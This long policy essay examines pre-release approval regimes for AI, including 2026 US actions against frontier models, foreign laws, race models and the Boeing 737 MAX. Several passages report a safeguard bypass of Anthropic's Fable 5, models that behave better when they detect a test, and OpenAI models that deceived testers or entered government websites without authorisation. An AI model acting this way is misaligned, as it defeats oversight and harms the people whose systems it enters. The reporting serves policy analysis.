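The FDA also approves a drug for a stated disease. Doctors may prescribe it for something else, but they still decide who gets it and usually watch for side effects. A general-purpose agent has no prescriber. Its reviewers would have to anticipate both its uses and its harms, whereas drug reviewers know from long experience to check for damage to the liver and heart.

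Drug trials can rely on a sample of patients because the body can't detect a trial and change its reaction to the drug, whereas an AI model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. Refusing approval also does less to prevent the use of an AI model. A rejected drug normally goes unused, but someone could steal a copy of a rejected model, and its developer might keep using it internally.

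In one respect, though, the claims agent is easier to test than a drug. The insurer could randomly assign claims to the agent or to its staff and have outside reviewers check the decisions without knowing who made them. If staff wrongly refuse one claim in 100 and the agent one in 200, a trial with about 4,700 claims in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An insurer that receives 200,000 claims a year would get the 9,400 it needs in about 17 days. It could repeat the trial whenever the model changed, while no drug company could afford to repeat its trials that often.

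The FDA doubts that its usual methods suit generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use this technology. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) explains that these devices change over time and their outputs vary, so the agency would need a different kind of evaluation before sale and rigorous monitoring afterwards. The paper proposes testing a device's competence, much as in the trainee-doctor scheme for supervised medical AI. The device would face the same tests again after a modification, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*.

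The agency has not decided how much to relax the first check. Its questions, listed in Digital Health Insights, include whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for better monitoring, and what to do when a company can't specify future changes in advance. The agency also asks about vendors that don't own the model underneath their product, as the home insurer might not.

### The case for an AI agency anyway

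Supporters of an equivalent agency reply that ignorance about AI is a reason to require approval. The AI Now Institute cites the law professor Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out.

The FDA's record gives this argument some support. Companies run clinical trials for new drugs, which the agency requires, but have run very few for AI devices, for which it seldom requires them. But requiring evidence works only if researchers know how to produce it. They knew how to run a randomised trial by 1962, whereas nobody yet has a dependable way to test a model that detects when it is being tested. An approval rule could therefore produce good evidence about claims agents fairly soon, while a frontier developer might spend a great deal on largely inconclusive tests.

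In another paper, the AI Now Institute wants developers to prove that their products bring specific benefits, because officials can't weigh a risk against a benefit that nobody has measured. This is reasonable for agents that endanger people who don't use them, but the drawbacks of the 1962 amendments are a reason for caution about requiring such proof for ordinary agents. If the home insurer has shown that its agent rarely refuses valid claims and can't lose more than a fixed sum in a day, an official has little reason to demand proof that it also saves the insurer money.

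Carpenter and Ezell stress that they do not rule out approval for frontier AI. Better tests may be developed, and authorities can learn from other kinds of AI regulation in the meantime. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that officials could probably detect an unreported project, at least while costs stay high. Drug companies have a strong reason to be honest with the FDA because their profits depend on its approval of their next products. AI developers release models far more often, so a developer that misled an authority might need its permission again within months.

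## Can a government run a release check quickly and fairly?

The Food and Drug Administration decides on new drugs under a statute and published rules. In summer 2026 the US government began to influence when frontier models could go on sale, though it had no statute written for the purpose and no published rules. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 waited only 13 days for a general release, which showed that a check can be quick, but the process did much worse on fairness.

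### An order that ruled out licensing

On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. An executive order instructs federal agencies and can't by itself bind private companies. This one gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark of hacking ability, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.

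Those 30 days come before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", so the public could wait longer than 30 days. If the partners then had access for two weeks before the public release, the total delay would be more than six weeks.

The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence. As is routine in executive orders, it also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer who submits a model has no legal claim to an answer by day 30 or to reasons for an unwelcome answer.

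### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. The government had tested the model beforehand and approved its deployment, according to a person close to the company quoted in the Miami Herald. Amazon researchers then got around some of its safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. An administration official said in Axios' *Scoop* that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

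Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. HSF Kramer, a law firm, reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't check its users' nationality that fast, so it turned both models off for everyone.

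The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds. One was a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to put interim controls on emerging technologies, and the other was a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The second is an odd basis for the order, because the order also covered Canadians.

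It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet is an export. The department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and gets a reply, but never sees the model's weights or code. The government's best counterargument is that a rival could copy the model through distillation, by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the replies. But the export rules let companies share a compiled program with foreigners in the United States even though a determined engineer can work out its source code, so the possibility of copying alone is probably not enough to make remote access an export.

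The government published no evidence, and although Bloomberg printed the letter on June 16, most of what outsiders know about the bypass comes from Anthropic. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that every model it later tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, taking Fable 5 offline protected nobody from that exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. The company also says that testers from CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for evaluating AI models, found its safeguards extraordinarily strong.

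On June 26 the department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped more harmless coding requests.

The order also affected companies that had built products on the model. If the home insurer's claims agent had run on Fable 5, it would have been unavailable for 19 days, during which about 10,400 of the insurer's 200,000 yearly claims would have arrived. The insurer could have switched to one of Anthropic's older models, which still worked, but nobody would have tested that version of the agent on claims.

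### GPT-5.6, the secret framework and the accord

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. The day before, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to start with a small group of government-approved partners. A source explained that the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI agreed, but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

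CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told reporters that the administration had approved the release. A White House official denied this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). OpenAI released the model broadly on July 9 (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

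The official was right about the law, since the government had only made a request. But OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose two models in one evening. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's pathway, according to S&P Global (2026). OpenAI had been cooperating before the Anthropic letter, so fear doesn't fully explain its actions, but refusing would still have taken courage.

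The administration finished the framework by its August deadline and kept it private. The June order had not classified it, but an official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that this didn't mean the administration would share it with everyone. Some of it leaked the next day. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks" but does not clearly define either term. It excludes open models, limits which employees can access a model during the review, and requires detailed access logs. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they would release. That makes the tests better evidence about what customers will get, but it leaves less time to fix anything before the planned launch.

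On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). They promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. These commitments appear to be morally rather than legally binding, as the headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* suggests.

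Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that under the accord each company has now agreed to form a safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same date. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish any work, so a company could meet every deadline without anyone having audited a model.

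| Step in 2026 | Legal basis | Evidence made public | Delay to a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of June 2 | The president's authority over federal agencies | The order itself; the benchmark is classified | Up to 30 days, then a partner stage of no fixed length |
| Directive of June 12 | Export Control Reform Act and export regulations | None from the government; the press obtained the letter | 14 days for Mythos 5's first partners, 19 for Fable 5 |
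| GPT-5.6 preview, June 26 | None; a request | No government test results | 13 days |
| Framework of August | The June order | None; press leaks | Up to 30 days |
| Accord of September 29 | None; a voluntary promise | The commitments, with dates added in December | None |

### The defence of a fast response

Congress had passed no law on frontier models when Amazon's report reached the government, and it had no time to pass one that weekend. Officials thought criminals or foreign spies might soon use the bypass against American computers, so they turned to an export power that could take effect the same day. Kessler told the House hearing that the government based the decision on its own assessment of the risk and not, as the press had suggested, on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. He also said that "is informed" letters don't need the review by other departments that licence applications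 get.

A simple rule shows how far this defence goes. Let q be the chance that the bypass gives attackers something they could not get elsewhere, H the harm it would then do each day, and C the daily cost of keeping the model offline. The pause is worth continuing for another day if

q × H > C

Suppose H is $500 million and C is $10 million. The pause is then justified whenever q is above 2%. An official with a worrying report and no time to check it could reasonably have believed q was that high on the evening of June 12. But the obvious check was to try the same prompts on older models. If they did what Fable 5 had done, q for that technique would fall close to zero. Such a test should take only days, so the need for speed is a good defence of the pause over the first weekend but a poor one by the third week, unless officials knew something they have not disclosed.

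The government may have had a reason other than the bypass. An official told Axios on June 12 that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps for a few weeks. Anthropic could fix a bypass by training a better classifier, but it could do very little about the security of federal computers. Without written reasons, neither the company nor its customers could tell what would end the order.

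The nationality rule also fit the danger poorly. On paper, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could not. Requiring Anthropic to send every request about hacking to a weaker model would have addressed the risk more directly and let the insurer's claims agent keep working.

### Secrecy, appeals, equal treatment and staff

There is a reasonable argument for keeping the benchmark's test questions secret, because developers could train a model to pass any test they had seen. The government could still publish the topics and the pass mark, as exam boards do. On September 9, a coalition of advocates asked the president to release the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Conner notes that it was still unpublished by October 13. Fortune (2026) reported in August that smaller developers did not know which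 models the framework covered or who the "trusted partners" were, so a start-up could not plan for a review it might have to go through.

A developer that disagrees with the government has few options. The June order provides no appeal. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions under it from the ordinary law on court review of agencies, so a challenger needs stronger grounds, such as showing that the department exceeded the powers Congress gave it. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, made that argument in a lawsuit on June 23. The department lifted the controls a week later, which gave the court less reason to decide the question. Anthropic did not sue. HSF Kramer suggests that negotiating may get faster results than litigation. That is probably good advice for a company losing revenue every day, but if companies negotiate instead of suing, courts may never properly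 test the government's legal theory.

Unequal treatment is harder to prove. On June 22, while Anthropic's models were under export controls, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber without any visible restriction. It scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether an agent can reproduce known software flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* mentions speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic because of its dispute with the Pentagon. The scores don't prove this, because officials said they were worried about a bypass as well as ability, and OpenAI faced its own restriction four days after the update. But nobody could rule out favouritism either. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing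 System* describes a hypothetical White House that gives one political party early access to a new model and denies it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but if the list of partners is unpublished, the public might not find out if it did.

A more worrying inequality is that the framework reviews only closed models, which a developer can switch off in minutes, even though nobody can recall an open model after its release. If officials excluded open models because they think these lag far enough behind to be safe for now, the framework should at least specify what happens when one catches up.

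A release check also needs people to do the technical work. Kessler said his bureau relies on CAISI for technical assessments. OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to help test their own model, and Anthropic has promised to provide staff and computing power to the government. Some reliance on developers is unavoidable, since nobody knows a model as well as its developer. But an authority still needs enough staff of its own to notice when the developer's explanation is wrong.

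Quick reviews require spare staff, because waits grow sharply as reviewers get busier. Suppose one team takes ten days on average to review a model, models arrive at random, and some reviews take much longer than others. If models arrive every 20 days on average, the average wait for a review to begin is about ten days. If they arrive every 12.5 days, the wait rises to 40 days, even though the team is still idle a fifth of the time. A second team would cut that wait to about two days. An agency that looks slightly overstaffed in a quiet month may therefore be the right size.

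Responsibility for the American check is also spread widely. The June order names the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA as leads, and several other offices as advisers. Before GPT-5.6 came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. That is understandable, but each extra approval can add delay, and a developer can't tell which office it has to persuade.

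### Europe, China and three American states

The European Union's AI Act relies mostly on conformity assessment, a check that a system meets the law's requirements before it goes on the market. The law lists high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. The provider does the check itself for most of these uses. It documents and tests the system, signs a declaration, and registers the system in a public database. Independent certifiers do the check mainly for some biometric systems and for AI inside products that already need independent certification, such as many medical devices. The home insurer's agent probably wouldn't need the check, because handling home insurance claims isn't on the list.

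These rules were due to apply from August 2026. The EU postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products, because European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies need in order to comply. The delay is a warning for American legislators who want standards within 180 days, since Europe ran late even with a detailed statute, two years and a large bureaucracy.

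Frontier models come under separate European rules, which the EU did not postpone in the same way. Once a model's training passes 10²⁵ operations, its developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, but it does not need approval to release the model. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, fine the developer and, if necessary, restrict or recall a model. The developer can challenge these decisions in the EU's courts.

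China has the closest thing to a licence for releasing AI. Under rules in force since August 2023, a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it opens to the public. Under the accompanying technical standard, testers draw 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it shouldn't. By the end of 2024 the authority had accepted 302 services, so the system can handle many filings, though each often takes months.

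A company can know in advance what a Chinese filing requires, whereas an American developer in August 2026 could not know what its own government would require. But much of the Chinese test covers political content, beginning with violations of "core socialist values", and this is censorship even though the criteria are published. The assessment also examines what a service writes rather than what an agent does, so it is a weak check on hacking. Companies don't need to file for models they use only internally.

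California, New York and Illinois require AI developers to disclose safety information. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under California's SB 53. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028. None of the three states requires developers to get permission before releasing a model, so their laws don't delay releases, and a developer can still release a dangerous model if it describes the model honestly.

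| | Permission needed before release? | Are the criteria public? | Time limit on the authority | How to contest a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal practice | Officially no | No | 30 days, not enforceable | No appeal in the June order |
| EU, high-risk uses | Usually the provider's own assessment | Yes, but technical standards were late | None for self-assessment | Appeal against a certifier; courts |
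| EU, frontier models | No | Yes, in general terms | None, since release doesn't wait | EU courts |
| China, public services | Yes | Yes, with pass marks | None for the security assessment | No special appeal |
| California, New York, Illinois | No | Yes | None, since release doesn't wait | State courts |

The American arrangement is backwards. The federal government has shown that it can stop a release, but it publishes almost nothing. The states can't stop one, although they make developers publish a good deal.

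### What a fair check needs

In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), sent in August, five senators asked six officials what standards the administration uses, what legal authority it has, who decides, and how a company can respond. Anthropic wants something similar. In its June 12 statement, it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but under a statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic had just lost its best product and still supported a power to block, so the disagreement is mainly about procedure.

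An authority should set its criteria first, because nobody can meet a deadline or argue an appeal without them. For bypasses of safeguards, Anthropic and several partners have proposed scoring four things: how much ability the bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. The Amazon technique would score very low on the first if Anthropic's retests were right. The authority should be careful about adding up the scores, since a bypass that adds enormous ability for one kind of attack could get a moderate total. It should also write the final criteria itself, because otherwise these developers would be setting the standard for their own products.

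When a review runs past its deadline, letting the authority extend it once, for a stated technical reason, would work better than automatic approval or refusal. Time spent waiting for the developer would not count toward the deadline. If the extension also ran out, the model could go to a limited number of customers while the review continued. GPT-5.6 was in roughly this position for its 13 days, and an outright ban would have been worse for its users.

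An emergency order needs a different timetable. The government should be able to act within hours, as it did on June 12, but it could be required to give the company written reasons within three days and a chance to reply within a week. The order would lapse after two weeks unless a judge extended it. On that schedule, Anthropic could have submitted its comparison with older models by June 19, and the government would have had to persuade a court by June 26 or let Fable 5 return. The senators also asked how officials would distinguish between an isolated bypass, a flaw the developer can fix, and an ability too dangerous to release, and written reasons would have forced the department to say which one it believed it had found.

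Much of the evidence will be secret, but US judges already read classified material in private. The authority could publish a short summary of each decision, covering what it tested, which threshold the model met or missed, and what the developer changed. It should do this for approvals too. The public still doesn't know what CAISI found in GPT-5.6, a model that took part in the attack on Hugging Face the same month. The review may have been sound, since OpenAI had reduced the model's safeguards for the test that went wrong, but outsiders can't judge that without a published decision.

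Courts are slow and know little about hacking, so their review can't replace good technical staff. It helps mainly because officials who expect to explain themselves to a judge will check the evidence sooner. The staff need to be in place before an emergency, with their own computers and a set of older models ready for comparison. If CAISI could run a reported bypass on ten existing models over a weekend, the Commerce Department would know by Monday whether the new model had added any danger.

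## What competition does to safety checks, and what safety checks do to competition

Safety testing takes time, which rivals can use to win customers. A developer that would prefer to test its agent thoroughly may release it early because it expects competitors to do the same.

### Two developers and one decision

Suppose two developers have built similar agents. Each must decide whether to test fully or release early, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives their profits in hundreds of millions of dollars.

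| | B tests fully | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | A earns 5, B earns 5 | A earns 1, B earns 7 |
| **A releases early** | A earns 7, B earns 1 | A earns 3, B earns 3 |

If B tests, A earns 7 by releasing early and 5 by testing. If B releases early, A earns 3 by doing the same and 1 by testing. Early release is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both release early and earn 3 each, although each would have earned 5 if both had tested.

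If every early release is penalized, a penalty F changes this when 7 − F is less than 5 and 3 − F is less than 1, which both require F to be above 2. With a penalty of 3, both firms test, neither pays the penalty, and each earns 5. If the authority catches only one early release in four, the penalty has to be above 8.

The firms might also keep testing without a law if they compete repeatedly. Suppose each would respond to one early release by the other by releasing early in every later round. A firm that cheats then gains 2 now and loses 2 in each later round, so it ends up no better off if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. This works only if each firm can see whether the other really tested, and it fails if one release could decide the whole market.

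Now suppose B is in a country where the law doesn't apply. B releases early, and A earns 1 by testing or 0 by releasing early, after a penalty of 3. The law still makes A test, but it cuts A's profit from 3 to 1 and raises B's from 3 to 7. The law may still be worth having if it prevents enough harm to other people, but A will no longer support it, and legislators will hear many complaints about B's advantage.

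### The race to build a very powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which only the first team to finish matters. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so caution always slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

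A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e measures enmity, so at e = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If nobody knows how capable any team is, cutting safety slightly raises a team's chance of winning at a rate of 1/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cost is a greater chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two balance when

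s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

When two teams compete with e = 1 and μ = 1, each chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to this case and two others with the same μ.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if no team knows any capability | If each knows only its own | If each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
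| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In this model, the race is safer when there is less enmity between teams and, in most cases, when there are fewer teams. If licensing kept out new developers, as critics fear, the race in the model would usually be safer. The race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities, because a team that knows it is behind takes more risks, and a leader cuts safety when it sees a rival close behind. AI developers publish test scores with nearly every release, so the last column is probably the closest to the present race. This is a reason to be careful about what a transparency law makes developers publish, although the result concerns knowledge of capabilities, not of safety measures.

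These percentages come from a model with one winner and one moment of danger, so they are not forecasts. Real developers release many AI models and can correct some mistakes. *To regulate or not* (2019) uses a race with many steps, in which safe developers spend more and move more slowly. When the prize is close, developers who ignore precautions tend to win, which leaves society worse off. When the prize is further away, strict rules can prevent some risks worth taking.

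Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a disaster hurts every team equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which even the prospect of a big shared disaster doesn't frighten players into testing, and they deploy "as if the risk were not there".

The two-firm game is slightly more hopeful if any early release brings an expected loss of 4 to each firm and a second early release adds no further danger. If B tests, A now earns 5 by testing and only 3 by releasing early. But if B releases early, the danger exists whatever A does, so A is better off releasing early too, losing 1 instead of 3. Each firm is therefore willing to test if it trusts the other to do so. An inspector who could confirm that both were testing might be enough to keep them testing, even without a penalty.

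### What each regime changes

In the original game, a firm gains 2 by releasing early, whatever its rival does. The next table shows how this gain changes under further assumptions. A firm that tests earns an extra 1 from a small permitted first stage. Early release adds a 30% chance of causing harm of 10, and courts make the firm pay as much of that as it can.

| Rule | Gain from releasing early | The choice it alters |
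|---|---|---|
| No rule | 2 | None |
| Licensing, with a certain penalty of 3 | −1 | Whether to release before approval |
| A permitted first stage, without a penalty | 1 | How widely to release at first |
| Liability, if the firm can pay in full | −1 | How much to test, and whether to release |
| Liability, if the firm can pay only 5 | 0.5 | The same, but too weakly |
| A tax of 1 on each agent released | 2 | Whether to release any agent |
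| A tax of 50% on profits | 1 | How much there is to win |

A tax on every agent doesn't change the race. A profits tax reduces the reward for winning but can't make testing the more profitable choice, since even at 90% a firm keeps 0.7 by releasing early and 0.5 by testing. The windfall clause similarly reduces the reward. Developers promise in advance to give away much of any extremely large profit, so they have less reason to take risks to win it.

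Combining rules can work where each alone would fail. Permitting a first stage reduces the gain from a full early release to 1. Even the firm that can pay only 5 expects to lose more than that in court, 1.5, so testing becomes the better choice.

A licence for public release might also encourage developers to make more use of their new models internally while they wait.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft makers already need approval under some of the most demanding safety rules in any industry before they sell a new design. The Boeing 737 MAX formally met those rules, but two of the planes crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

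In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling jet with engines that burned about 15% less fuel. American Airlines, for years a loyal Boeing customer, agreed the following July to order 260 Airbus jets. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft, which would have taken years longer. In August 2011 it chose instead to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s.

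Airlines wanted their 737 pilots to fly the new 737 MAX without expensive simulator training. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if regulators required the training. Any new feature that pilots would have to practise therefore threatened sales.

The new engines were larger, and Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher, where they could push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added a program called MCAS that moved part of the tail to push the nose back down. Boeing first designed it for rare manoeuvres at high speed, but in 2016 extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. MCAS relied on a single sensor, although the plane carried two.

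The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had long let employees on Boeing's payroll do much of its certification work. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. When Boeing surveyed these employees that year, 39% of those who replied saw potential for undue pressure on their work, a House committee reported in 2020. The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, a delay that would have been catastrophic in flight. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this.

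The FAA officials who decided on pilot training didn't know how far Boeing had extended MCAS. They agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual and to accept a short computer course. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived them. A jury acquitted one pilot of fraud in 2022, and prosecutors never charged the other.

On October 29, 2018, a false sensor reading caused MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, to push down the nose of a Lion Air plane repeatedly until it hit the sea, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It sent pilots a warning and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after the same kind of failure, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months and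 required simulator training for pilots before it flew again.

The crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, far more than any training discount. That penalty came too late and looked too unlikely to change the design. Competition explains Boeing's hurry but doesn't fully explain the crashes, because Airbus faced the same competition and had no comparable disaster. Airbus's jet stood higher off the ground, which made larger engines easier to fit. Boeing's harder problem should have led to a closer review, but the review depended on Boeing's own employees, and the company needed the plane approved.

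An AI authority with few experts would probably delegate too. It could safely leave familiar tests to a developer's staff, but it should run the tests itself when a feature is new or when the developer changes a feature after the first review, as Boeing did with MCAS. Deadlines put similar pressure even on a regulator's own staff, judging by the FDA's hurried drug approvals.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

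AI developers' safety frameworks are more openly conditional on competition than aviation rules ever were. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

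An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do about "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
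| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Delay as needed until its own protections match or exceed theirs |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |

The table includes no commitment to delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the two-firm game predicts an early release. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but a rival deciding whether to pause can't rely on that.

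Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Since the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic can go ahead partly on the grounds that its model adds little to the risk other developers have already created. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says this decision needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. The old promise was weaker than many readers thought. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company, says Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if rivals didn't adopt similar ones.

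Other companies have written similar clauses. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm the facts, announce the change, judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

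OpenAI's conditions are the better model because a public announcement lets outsiders dispute the claim about the rival. But small increases in risk can still add up. If one careless release creates a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe and ten other developers each add a tenth of a percentage point, the total doubles to 2%, even though each of the ten can truthfully call its own contribution small.

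### Two companies that waited

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model had failed to meet the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

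A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that the company would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI had also slowed the release of its previous model, GPT-6 Astra, to test the model's hacking abilities further, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

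No law required any of this, so the two-firm game is clearly too simple. But OpenAI did not face the game's choice between 7 and 5. It had started selling GPT-6 Astra only weeks before, so it still had a strong product. Business customers don't want an agent that deceives them, so releasing such a model early is less profitable. OpenAI's president was also due the next day at the White House, where the company signed the September accord. And the wait was short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17, seven weeks after the announcement.

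Anthropic announced a delay of its own on November 30, putting off pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier work to safety-related projects. The models already on sale were unaffected. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. One day's share price is only mild evidence against the idea that investors punish any delay.

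*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" that could make such choices more common. When new employees tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some safety practice, those companies become more interested in it. In the two-firm game, a firm would do better to test if testing brought in staff and customers worth more than 2. Amodei's evidence is his own experience of recruiting, and the effect is easier to believe for publishing a safety report than for giving up half a year of sales. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticizes Amodei for asserting, more than arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

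Neither company has yet waited for months while a rival sold something much better.

### Moving abroad

Some companies move to escape rules, as Uber did when it took its test cars from California to Arizona. Whether moving helps depends on what triggers the rule. A Swiss drug company can't avoid American drug approval by staying in Switzerland, because the rule applies to anything it sells in America. A release check for AI can work the same way. A developer that moved its laboratory to another country would still need permission to sell its agent to American customers.

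The argument is weaker still for the home insurer, because it and its competitors must hold a licence wherever they sell policies. If a state required every insurer to test its claims agent, none could gain an advantage by hiring programmers in another country.

Relocation is a more serious problem for rules on training and internal use, which depend on where the developer works. A frontier developer would need chips, electricity and specialists in the new country, so it couldn't move quickly, but it could build its next data centre there. The United States could reduce the temptation to relocate by attaching safety conditions to chip exports. This would work only while American and allied companies make the best chips.

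### China and the cost of waiting

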